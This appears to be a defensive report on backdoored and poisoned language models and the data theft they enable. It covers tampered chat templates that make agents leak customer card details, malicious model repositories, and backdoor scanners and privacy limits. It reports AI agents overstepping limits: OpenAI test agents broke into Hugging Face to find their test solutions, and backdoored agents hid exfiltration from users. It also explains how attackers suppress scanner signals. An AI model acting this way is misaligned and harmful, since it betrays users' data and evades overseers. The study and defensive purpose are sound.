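A test with a shopping agent built on Qwen3-14B met all three conditions for a leak. The customer had given the agent card details to buy two items from a mock shop, the checkout page activated the tampered template, and the agent could send data out through its browser. In all four trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three other trials that never reached the checkout, it sent nothing to the server.

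A tampered template can also affect people who never use the model. In another test, a coding agent built a web application and, when triggered, added a link to the attacker's script. When someone opened the application, the script stole login credentials from their browser. The agent did not mention the script when it explained its work.

Results were less consistent on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for attacks on agents. Two models carried out the attacker's task 61% and 69% of the time, but Qwen3-8B did so only 19% of the time, often because it kept to the user's task or reached its output limit while still reasoning. A defence that marks off outside material had no measurable effect, because the template puts the attacker's instruction in the part of the text reserved for the operator.

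Hugging Face's security scans did not flag a model that the researchers had uploaded with a tampered template. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out. Templates are readable text, so a company can compare the one it downloaded with the original publisher's version. That comparison would also turn up harmless changes, such as added safety rules, which someone would have to review.

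### A customer-service agent, step by step

Suppose an online shop downloads a fine-tuned model and uses it as an agent to answer customers. The agent can look up orders, which include names, addresses and phone numbers, and can visit couriers' websites to track parcels. Its hidden behaviour starts when a customer mentions a certain kind of delivery problem. The agent looks up the order, sends the customer's details to an attacker's server while checking the courier's site, and gives the customer a correct delivery date.

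If the shop handles 10,000 conversations a month, the agent might look up an order in 6,000 of them, and 5% of those customers might mention the trigger topic. At the average activation rate of 97% that Zhang and Pei measured for triggers of two or three words, the agent would try to send out the details of 291 customers. The result depends on which condition the shop removes:

- If the lookup shows only the delivery status, the agent still makes 291 attempts, but they contain little of value.
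- If no customer mentions the topic, the agent makes almost no attempts, and the shop learns nothing about the backdoor.
- If the agent can contact only the couriers' sites, all 291 attempts fail, and the shop has 291 refused requests to investigate.

The table follows the attack from the download onwards and marks where the shop could see or stop it.

| Point in the process | What the shop could see or do | Main weakness |
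|---|---|---|
| Downloading the model | Compare the template with the publisher's, and test the agent with its real tools while recording every tool call | Harmless template changes cause alarms, and the tests may miss the trigger |
| The customer's message | See very little, because the customer is asking a genuine question | The shop doesn't know which topic is the trigger |
| The order lookup | Show the agent only the signed-in customer's order, without details it doesn't need | Some tasks require an address or phone number |
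| The outgoing request | Check the request against the conversation before it runs, and refuse unapproved destinations | False alarms, and a delay for each check |
| The reply | Look for unexpected links or requests for personal information | A normal reply doesn't show that the agent behaved normally |
| The activity log | Search for lookups followed by unusual requests, and for details from a decoy order | The shop may find the leak only after the data has gone |

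The decoy would be an invented order whose details should never leave the shop's systems, similar to the planted secrets that Haryati and Zychlinski suggest for detecting theft. Zhang and Pei also propose, but did not test, separating tools that read private data from tools that contact the outside world, so that the agent needs explicit permission to use both in one task. In the shop, one program could look up the order and pass only the tracking number to another that contacts the courier.

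Limiting lookups to the signed-in customer's orders matters even if the agent has no internet access. Without that limit, the attacker could pose as a customer, mention the trigger topic and receive another customer's address in the reply.

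## Recorded incidents and what each one shows

A limited search found no confirmed case of poisoned training data making a deployed model leak its users' data. In separate incidents, attackers have stolen data with malicious AI packages, model files and datasets, and other people have planted content to sabotage or steer models.

To confirm that a poisoned model had leaked users' data, someone would have to find the poison, catch the data leaving, and show that the poison was the cause. The last step is easy to get wrong, because AI services also leak data for simpler reasons. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises a test by the security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing a unique web address and decoy login details. Strangers later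 visited the addresses and used the logins. Dragos blames break-ins at the providers, marketplace companies that read customers' prompts without permission, and careless handling of data. The leaked decoys alone could not show whether any of the services were also running poisoned models.

### Malicious packages and model files

An early case involved PyTorch, software that many developers use to train neural networks. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to the public index of Python software under the same name as a component of PyTorch's nightly build (an unfinished version released daily). For five days, anyone installing the nightly build on Linux could get the malicious package instead of the real one. PyTorch's developers reported that the malicious package collected the keys people use to log in to other computers, along with up to 1,000 files from the user's home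 folder.

The package sent the data out through domain name lookups, the same route that stayed open in Haryati and Zychlinski's test after they blocked ordinary web traffic. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected. The uploader later claimed to be a security researcher, but the package had taken private keys, which aren't needed to prove that an attack works. The attack took data from people who build models and had no known effect on the models.

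#### The fake OpenAI repository

In May 2026, an account called Open-OSS copied the Hugging Face page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word, but told people to run a file that came with the copy. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), on a Windows computer the file appeared to load a model but was fetching further instructions from a public text-sharing site. These instructions installed a program that collected saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. The attacker could change the instructions at any time without changing the repository, so checking the repository's files would not have shown what the attack currently did.

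The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. All but ten of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that fitted one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly the same malicious code, which another account had uploaded two weeks earlier. Several used the names of well-known models.

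Hugging Face confirmed that the repository broke its rules and removed it. HiddenLayer had watched the malware send out data in a test environment, so there is little doubt about what it did. The number of people who lost data is unknown.

#### An AI agent that stole its own keys

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case JFrog reported in November. An AI agent running on GPT-5.4 uploaded a fake Llama model whose files contained code for stealing credentials. The code could run when someone loaded the model and allowed its scripts to run. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the code posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them.

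Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. This model had no weights, so it hadn't learned anything, and any theft through it can't be a case of poisoning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of a victim other than the agent and couldn't identify the person directing the agent.

The code sent stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face itself. A company whose servers download models from Hugging Face has probably approved the site as a destination, so blocking unfamiliar websites would not have stopped the transfer. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) had described a similar trick in April, when a malicious package for JavaScript developers began storing stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets. A backdoored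 agent could use the same route. In the online shop example, the leak failed because the agent could contact only couriers' websites, but that protection would be much weaker if strangers could receive uploads through those sites.

### One repository in 655,000

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious ones. The rate is

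5 ÷ 3,273,389 ≈ 0.0000015

or about one repository in 655,000. All five contained GGUF files, a format for running models on a personal computer. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, gives the number of GGUF repositories as 226,310, which makes the rate among these about one in 45,000. Neither figure is a stable estimate, since only two accounts were responsible for all five repositories and three of the models were identical. One more busy attacker could have doubled the rate.

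The five models were "uncensored", meaning they were meant to refuse fewer requests. An account called Mir2k hid a Windows program at the end of two model files, where the software that runs models never reads. The chat templates were harmless until 26 November, when the account replaced them with ones that made the model begin every reply with a command for the user to run. The command extracted the hidden program, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. The other account, timdedid, used a template in which a common phrase triggered an instruction for any agent with the right tools to download and run a script.

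These are real uses of the template attack that Fogel and colleagues had tested in the laboratory earlier in the year, and Düzgün points out the resemblance. Of all the recorded cases, they come closest to a backdoored model that steals from its users, because the attack reaches people through their conversation with the model. But the instruction comes from the template, and the hidden program or the script carries out the attack on the victim's computer.

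#### Why downloads are not victims

By 27 November, the five models had 2,428 downloads in total. Düzgün calls these victims in the article's title, but says in the text only that at most 2,428 users were affected, because Hugging Face counts downloads and one person can download a file several times. Attackers can also inflate the count, as the fake OpenAI repository suggests.

Someone who downloaded a file may still have been safe. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) splits the total into 1,946 downloads of the two Mir2k models and 482 of the three timdedid models. Mir2k uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November, so copies from the first few days contain the hidden program but not the template with the instruction to run it. Loading any of the five models does no harm by itself. The user has to paste the command into a terminal or have given an agent permission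 to run commands. Nobody has reported how many people did either.

The count could also leave out people who downloaded the copy Timdedid posted on Ollama, another model-sharing service, because Hugging Face's counter doesn't include those downloads. Faisal reports that Hugging Face later disabled the five repositories but that the Ollama copy was still available on 28 November.

#### What the scan could not see

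Düzgün's scan examined chat templates as text, and the accompanying tool also looks for extra data after the end of the weights. These checks can find a suspicious command or a hidden program without running the model, although antivirus software had raised no alert about the live files.

Such a scan would not detect a backdoor in the weights. A backdoored model's weights are ordinary numbers stored in the usual place, and the file can be the same size as a clean one. The malicious behaviour comes from how billions of these numbers act together on an input that contains the trigger, not from any single one, so a program that only reads the file has nothing to match against.

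The tool can also rebuild an infected file without the hidden program, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so any backdoor planted in them would remain in the "clean" copy. Comparing these models with the originals would not help much, because making a model uncensored usually involves changing its weights, and those changes could make a backdoor hard to spot.

The rate of one in 655,000 therefore applies only to malicious templates and hidden programs that were online on one day. It leaves out repositories that Hugging Face had already taken down, including the 13 from two days earlier. JFrog counted 495 malicious models over all of 2025, so the two numbers don't conflict. The share of models with poisoned weights could be smaller or much larger than either figure suggests.

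### The dataset that broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face's computers automatically open uploaded datasets, for example to show visitors the first few rows. In July 2026, AI agents used this to break in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a malicious dataset had run code on one of these computers, but the company didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing their hacking skills, and they had gone looking for the solutions to their test tasks.

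According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent published a dataset on 11 July containing a file that pointed to other files on whatever machine opened it. A Hugging Face machine opened the dataset and returned the contents of its own private files, including login credentials, as though they were rows of data. Later that day, an agent found that it could run commands on the machine through the dataset's configuration. Agents eventually ran code on 41 Hugging Face machines.

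Hugging Face's first disclosure described both methods as ways of running code. The security company Elastic, summarising Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes the first method as a file leak, which agrees with OpenAI's account.

With this access, the agents took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and internal messaging system. They used some of the credentials to copy private data, including four code repositories.

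Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and it verified that its published software was clean. According to OpenAI, however, the agents modified one private source repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change, which never reached a release. They also used public datasets on the site to pass commands to the machines they controlled and to store stolen data.

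The evidence for this incident is unusually good because both OpenAI and Hugging Face had records of it. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion independently and replaced two of them.

But the dataset acted as malware, and neither company describes a model learning anything from it. The incident matters for poisoning mainly because of the access the agents gained. On 10 July, one of them had found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the site. An attacker with such credentials might be able to add poisoned examples to datasets that other people already trust, without having to persuade a developer to use a stranger's data, which is the hardest part of many poisoning attacks.

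### Content planted to damage or steer models

Other people have tried to change what models learn or remember, but the known campaigns were not trying to collect data.

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, asks website owners to serve faulty material to the crawlers that gather training data. Much of this material is computer code with subtle mistakes. The organisers say openly that they want to damage AI systems. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that such efforts could cause a lot of collateral damage.

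Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that deliberately faulty code can get through a public filtering pipeline. It is not known whether Poison Fountain has made any commercial model worse. Even if it has, writing bad code does not make a model reveal information about its users. Somebody would need to design the poison for that purpose, for example by including conversations in which an assistant passes on what its user has typed.

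The Pravda network is the best-documented case of material that may have been written for models to read. It consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. The sites attract few human readers, which is one reason researchers suspect they are aimed at search engines and chatbots. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their replies.

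That result doesn't show that the network had poisoned anyone's training data. Many chatbots search the web before answering, so they may have found the articles when they were asked. Some cited the network's pages as sources, which suggests they used search. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked different questions and found that only 5% of replies repeated disinformation, a much lower figure. They also found that chatbots mostly cited the network on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. To test for poisoning, researchers would have to turn off web search and compare a model trained on the network's articles with one trained without them, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model.

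Thirty-one companies tried to plant promotional notes in people's AI assistants. Their intent is clearer because Microsoft could read the instructions in the links they used. Of the three campaigns, this one would be the easiest to turn into data theft, since an attacker wouldn't have to wait for anyone to train a model.

### Demonstrations by researchers

In July 2026, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear demonstrated that poisoning an open model can be cheap. The low cost makes real attacks more plausible, but the demonstration was not an attack on anyone's users, and it doesn't show that any attacker has used the technique.

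*Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and saved models could hijack coding agents and make them run malicious code on a developer's computer. Coding agents often have access to passwords and private source code, so this would be a serious way to steal data if attackers adopted it.

One case falls between a demonstration and an attack. *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up* claims that its author put a backdoor into a public dataset and left it there for six months. The dataset was downloaded 2,400 times, most often in January. In April 2026, the author told Hugging Face which rows were poisoned, and the company removed the dataset within 48 hours. When the author asked it to warn the people who had downloaded the dataset, the company reportedly replied that it had no way to do so.

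If the story is true, a stranger exposed real developers to poisoned training data without their consent. Nobody has verified it, and the dataset's page is gone. The author doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on the data or whether the backdoor ever activated. The 2,400 downloads are an even poorer measure of victims than the downloads in Düzgün's scan, because a download here leads to harm only if someone trains a model on the data, the backdoor survives, and a user triggers it.

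Published summaries sometimes blur these distinctions. Vectra AI writes that data poisoning is no longer a theoretical threat and gives two examples, neither of which is an attack on a deployed model's training data. One is the malware in the fake OpenAI repository, which needed no poisoned training data. The other, published in *Nature Medicine*, is an experiment on medical misinformation.

### Why there may be no confirmed case

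Attackers may rarely poison datasets to steal private data because using malware is easier. Once someone ran a single file from the fake OpenAI repository, the malware could take every password saved in their browser. Someone who poisons a dataset has to wait for a developer to train on it, and then for someone to use the model where it can leak private data. Poisoning would make more sense for an attacker who wants data that malware can't easily reach, or access to many companies through one popular model.

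Attackers may also have succeeded without anyone noticing, since a backdoored agent can hide a theft from its user, as in the *SilentCall* experiments. Malware leaves a file that other people can examine, but the evidence of poisoning may be a few hundred examples in a training set that the developer has deleted or never published. The leak itself happens at a different company, which may keep its activity logs for only a few weeks.

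How much the lack of cases means depends on how likely an attack is to become public. Suppose there have been *n* successful attacks, and each independently has a probability *d* of becoming public. The chance that none has become public is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If *d*, the chance of detecting each attack, is 50%, five attacks would all stay hidden about 3% of the time. If *d* is 1%, 100 attacks would all stay hidden about 37% of the time.

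For malicious files, *d* may be fairly high. Hugging Face disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories on the day they appeared, and the fake OpenAI repository lasted less than a day after it began to attract attention. For poisoned data, *d* is probably much lower. If the anonymous author's story is accurate, the poisoned dataset came down only because its creator reported it. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore decent evidence that attackers aren't running large, careless campaigns that use poisoned models to steal data. It is much weaker evidence against a small number of careful attacks.

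A company that suspected a leak could get stronger evidence by running the suspect model and a trusted one in identical deployments, each with different decoys like those in the Dragos test. If strangers used only the decoys from the suspect model's conversations, a break-in at the provider would be a less likely explanation, since it should expose both sets. The company might then find in its logs that the model had sent the decoys out. It would still need to rule out a tampered template by replacing it with the official one. To attribute the leak to poisoned training data, someone would have to find the poisoned examples and show that a model trained without them no longer leaked.

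The table separates what is known about each case from whether it involved poisoning.

| Case | What someone tampered with | Data taken | Who confirmed it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly build, December 2022 | A software package | Keys and files from developers' computers | PyTorch's developers | Strong for malware; no sign of poisoning |
| Fake OpenAI repository, May 2026 | A script on a copied model page | Passwords, cookies and wallets, though no victims are identified | HiddenLayer; Hugging Face removed it | Strong for malware; the download count is unreliable |
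| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Dataset files and their configuration | Company credentials and private data | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Very strong for theft; no known effect on a model's training |
| AI agent's fake models, November 2026 | Code that came with the models | The agent's own keys | JFrog, according to ThreatRoundup | Good for malware; no known outside victim |
| Mir2k and timdedid models, November 2026 | Chat templates, plus a hidden program in two files | No confirmed theft | Düzgün | Good that the files were malicious; the scan could not test the weights |
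| Decoys sent to AI services, 2026 | No known tampering with a model | Users' prompts, represented by decoys | Dragos, according to BagheeraAltered | Good for leaks, but with other causes than poisoning |
| Poison Fountain, from January 2026 | Web pages meant for crawlers | None | Its organisers | Strong for intent; effect on commercial models unknown |
| Pravda network, tested in 2025 | News websites | None | NewsGuard | Good that chatbots repeated its claims; weak that training was the cause |
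| Planted assistant memories, 2026 | Assistants' saved notes | None | Microsoft | Strong for attempts; results varied between assistants |
| Anonymous poisoned dataset, removed in April 2026 | Rows of a public dataset | None known | Only its author | Weak; no known effect on any model |

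## Detecting poisoned data and models, and limiting what they can leak

Defenders can check the data and the model for poisoning, and they can limit what a poisoned model could leak. No existing test can show that a model is clean, so a company with sensitive data needs those limits even if every check finds nothing.

### Checks on the data

The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It recommends that developers log where data came from and every later change to it. The log should allow new entries but no changes to old ones, and anyone who changes the data should digitally sign the change.

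Such a log doesn't detect poison by itself, but if someone finds a poisoned example, the developer can use the log to trace its supplier and check everything else from the same source. Tracing works less well for web text, because the log may record a page's address correctly but not who wrote the comments on it.

A hash check detects any change to a file after its hash was computed, and it takes little compute. But it can reject a lot of harmless data, such as resized images. In one dataset that Carlini and colleagues examined, the check would have discarded 62% of the images still online.

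A hash also can't reveal poison that was already in the file when its owner published it, as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* points out. Cybersecurity agencies from eight countries back this guide to AI supply chains, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) updated in March. It advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated machines until they have tested it.

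Removing duplicates makes a model less likely to memorise a record by accident. It should also weaken attacks like those in *Truth Serum*, which add several copies of a target record. Attackers can vary the copies, so the NSA recommends looking for near-duplicates too. Removing duplicates would probably do little against the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor, because they shared little except the trigger.

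Filters are poor at detecting poison that looks like ordinary text. The best one that Furukawa and Oprea tried had an F1 score of 0.378, and most guard models that Boisvert and colleagues tested missed nearly all the poisoned agent recordings. The NSA calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and doesn't prescribe a method, but it suggests trusting an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many websites. This would hinder an attacker who owns a few domains, but it might help one who can post the same comment on thousands of pages.

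Some of the NSA's other advice doesn't suit backdoors. The agency recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but Souly and colleagues found that diluting the poison this way made little difference. It also treats a sudden change in a system's performance as a likely attack and a gradual one as natural drift, but a backdoor may not change performance on ordinary inputs.

The most dependable protection at this stage is to leave sensitive details out of the training data. Both guides recommend replacing them with realistic substitutes where possible. Poisoning cannot make a model memorise a phone number that was never in its training data. However, automatic masking misses some details, and some tasks need the real ones.

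A company that downloads a base model can't check the data the model was trained on. The NSA advises such companies to ask the developer to certify that the training data contained nothing the developer knew to be compromised. This certification doesn't cover poisoned data the developer failed to find, and it is hard to verify because most developers document their pretraining poorly.

### Differential privacy

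Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the result of training. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce different models. Let *M* be the training procedure, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are identical except that *D* has one extra record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible finished models,

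P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*) + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives more protection. The small allowance δ, often around 0.00001, covers rare results for which the first part of the limit fails.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. The attacker studies the finished model and decides whether the record was in the training data. Let *S* be the set of models for which the attacker would answer yes. If the record was there, the chance of a yes is P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*), which is the true positive rate. If it wasn't, the chance is P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*), which is the false positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

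true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

This also applies to attackers who can only query the model, since its answers can't reveal more about the training data than the model itself does.

If ε is 1, δ is 0.00001 and the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate can be at most 2.718 × 0.001 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0027, or 0.27%. At the same false positive rate, the poisoned test in *Truth Serum* identified 59% of the target photos that were in the training data. If 100 out of 1,000 people were in the data, an attacker held to the 0.27% limit would, on average, correctly name at most 0.27 people and wrongly name 0.9.

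The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At the same false positive rate, the limit is 2.0% for ε = 3 and 14.8% for ε = 5. For ε = 8, the formula gives 298%, so it no longer restricts the attacker.

#### Why poison doesn't break the limit

The definition covers every pair of datasets that differ by one record, including pairs in which an attacker wrote all the other records. The poison is then in both *D* and *D*′. It can make the model less accurate or change its behaviour, but it can't make the two sets of results easier to tell apart than ε and δ allow.

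The usual method, DP-SGD, does this by computing a separate update for each example at each training step, shrinking any update above a fixed size, and adding random noise to the total. It would therefore cap the extra influence that mislabelled copies gave the original photo in *Truth Serum*.

The limit applies to one record at a time. If the same personal detail appears in *k* records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(*k*ε). With ε = 1 and ten copies, as in the tests by Wen and colleagues, the factor rises from 2.7 to about 22,000. Removing duplicates before training therefore makes the guarantee much more useful. For the same reason, differential privacy is not a reliable defence against backdoors. Although it restricts the effect of one poisoned document, its limit on the combined effect of 250 is far too loose to be useful.

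#### How close an attacker can get

The privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes a worst case, in which the attacker sees every training step and the target record always affects the same weight as strongly as possible. A real attacker usually sees only the finished model. Many developers therefore assumed that models would leak much less than the proof allows, and some accepted privacy budgets (ε) above 8.

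Feng and Tramèr tested this assumption by altering a base model so that one unit responded only to a chosen target record. Whenever the target appeared in training, almost all of its update went to that unit's weights, much as in the worst case. The attacker could query the model on the target before and after fine-tuning and measure how much the output changed.

They expressed the leak as a budget by rearranging the limit:

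ε̃ = max over *t* of log[(true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate]

The attacker decides that the target was in the data if the size of the change exceeds *t*. If ε̃ equalled ε, the attack would leak as much as the guarantee allows. The table shows the results for small image classifiers in which only the final layer was trainable.

| Guaranteed budget ε | Share of the budget the attack reached | Passes through the data | Accuracy on new photos |
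|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 3 | 36.4% |
| 3 | 73% | 27 | 42.0% |
| 5 | 72% | 69 | 42.7% |
| 8 | 72% | 156 | 42.1% |

At ε = 8, the attack reached about 5.8, so at the best threshold the true positive rate was roughly 300 times the false positive rate. Feng and Tramèr calculated these rates from a formula instead of counting successes over many training runs. The shares in the table assume that the whole update went to the unit's weights, but Feng and Tramèr estimated that 97% did, so the real figures would be slightly lower.

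The results suggest that a company using a stranger's base model should choose its privacy budget for the worst case. However, with the amount of noise fixed, the stricter budget of ε = 1 allowed only three passes through the data, and the model was less accurate than at ε = 3.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy protects only the records used in the training it is applied to. If a company applies it only during fine-tuning, it doesn't protect the data of people in the pretraining set. It also doesn't protect what users type later, the files they upload or the accounts they connect, because the model reads these directly. A backdoored agent could send a customer's address to an attacker even if its training had a perfect privacy guarantee.

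The guarantee also allows a model to reveal facts about a whole group, such as the share of patients with a certain illness, because these facts barely depend on any one person. It holds only if the training code adds the noise, and tampered code may not.

### Scanning models for backdoors

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews several years of research funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. One detection method looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the defender has reference models for comparison. Another, trigger inversion, searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the most successful method in the programme's tests, but needs much more computing power.

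Models can also develop triggers by accident. For example, an image classifier might learn to associate cows with grass and mislabel other animals standing on it. Such a shortcut is a real weakness, but a scanner that finds one hasn't found evidence of an attack. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models have too many possible text inputs for traditional detection methods to be computationally feasible.

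#### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to narrow this search. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the model itself can supply likely triggers. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects its output under 510 different settings. It then looks for pieces of text that keep recurring and gives each candidate a score:

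score = average over test prompts of (*a* × attention + *b* × entropy + *c* × log-likelihood)

Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures how varied the model's next words could be. The log-likelihood measures how probable its usual reply remains with the candidate present. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* set the balance between them. A real trigger tends to lower all three measures, because the model handles it separately from the prompt and switches to a narrow, unusual response. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates greatly changes the model's replies.

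The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had a backdoor producing a fixed sentence, and five of six that had one producing insecure code. The researchers themselves had poisoned all but two of the models. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, a scanner would flag about 33,000 of the 3.3 million public repositories on Hugging Face.

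The researchers also tested BAIT, the scanner that failed to tell a clean model from a poisoned one in the PoisonedAlign experiments. BAIT finished within 24 hours on only three model families. In those, it found 43% to 92% of the backdoored models, compared with 67% to 100% for Microsoft's scanner.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner needs no extra training but needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The researchers didn't test it on a backdoor that steals data, where the output would vary with each user's details. Checking for suspicious tool calls would require a new test. Base models altered to make fine-tuning data easier to extract may have no trigger phrase for the scanner to find.

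#### Triggers based on meaning

A trigger that is a topic or an ordinary situation is harder to recover than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the sampling idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model with a backdoor for obsessive messages about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 outputs that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The paper didn't test the full scanner, but the scanner can't score a trigger that never appears in the output.

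Qin, Hua and colleagues gave the defender an advantage by assuming the harmful behaviour was already known. They could work out meaning-based triggers in simple test models, but their methods failed in more realistic ones.

Another method looks for the trigger in the weights of a fine-tuned model, without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the top candidate, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, was often part of the real trigger. The researchers also attacked their own method and found that an attacker who knows which statistic the defender uses can suppress the signal during training without weakening the backdoor. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence that a model is clean if the attacker may have known how the scan works.

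### Trying to remove a backdoor

A company that suspects a backdoor can try to remove it. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than 200 experiments, compared defences. It used five poisoning methods to plant backdoors in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. When the trigger appeared, some backdoors made the model refuse ordinary requests, and others made it obey harmful ones. The table gives average attack success rates.

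| Defence | Refusing ordinary requests | Obeying harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.1% |
| Further fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Quantisation (lower-precision weights) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning (removing some weights) | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Different decoding (how the model picks tokens) | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CROW (training for consistency between layers) | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen (replacing tokens that a second model finds unlikely) | 0.1% | 42.2% |

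CleanGen almost eliminated the refusals, but it needs a trusted second model whenever the first one generates text. Pruning raised perplexity from 7.7 to 11.9 in the refusal tests, so it also made the model's ordinary output worse.

None of the defences worked well against backdoors that make models obey harmful requests. Some of the attacks' remaining success may not come from the backdoor, because some chat models already obey such requests without a trigger. In *BackdoorLLM*, one Mistral model did so more than 61% of the time. The defence tests don't include data theft, so we can't tell from them which column a data-stealing backdoor would resemble.

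A defence that works on one kind of attack may fail on another. Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security found that defences designed for one stage rarely stopped attacks from another. Replacing a suspect model is safer than repairing it. Reese and colleagues describe completely removing an attack's effects as an unsolved problem, since a defender can reduce the danger but can't be certain that nothing remains.

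### File formats, signatures and templates

Safe file formats store a model's weights as plain data, without code that runs when someone opens the file. NCSC-NZ reports that these formats rarely have significant downsides and recommends using them wherever possible. They block the kind of malware found in some pickle files, but the weights themselves can still be poisoned. A company may also have to give up some popular models that can only be loaded by running the code that comes with them.

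A digital signature shows who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This would expose a copy that someone had altered or uploaded under another company's name, provided the user confirms that the key belongs to the real publisher. A signature does not protect against a dishonest publisher or one who unknowingly signs a poisoned model.

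NCSC-NZ also advises organisations to keep a register of model versions they have tested and approved. This would help against changes like the one in November 2026, when an attacker replaced harmless chat templates in models that were already online. A company that had approved the earlier version would not load the new template until someone had reviewed it, provided the signature or hash covered the template as well as the weights.

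Comparing a chat template with the original publisher's is easy, but there is no good estimate of how often this catches attacks or raises false alarms. Automatic scans can miss a tampered template, as Hugging Face's did in the test by Fogel and colleagues. Using the official template removes a backdoor that someone else added, but not one that the publisher put there.

### Limits while the model is running

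A model can't open a database or send an email by itself. It writes a request, and other software carries it out. That software can block a request whether it came from poisoned weights, a tampered template, an injected instruction or a mistake, so defenders don't need to know whether the model is poisoned. By contrast, instruction-hierarchy training relies on the model's own behaviour, which a backdoor can change.

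The model must not be able to alter these limits. They must also match what the system can actually reach. This was not true for the K2-Horizon team, whose access token also opened private repositories that nobody had meant to include.

#### Access to data

An agent should see only the records it needs for the current task. This limits how much a backdoor can leak, even if it activates every time. Setting these permissions takes extra work, and an agent with too little access may fail at legitimate tasks.

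A company that fine-tunes a model on private data also has to control who can query it. The NSA recommends giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. By that reasoning, only staff who are allowed to read a hospital's notes should be able to use a model trained on those notes.

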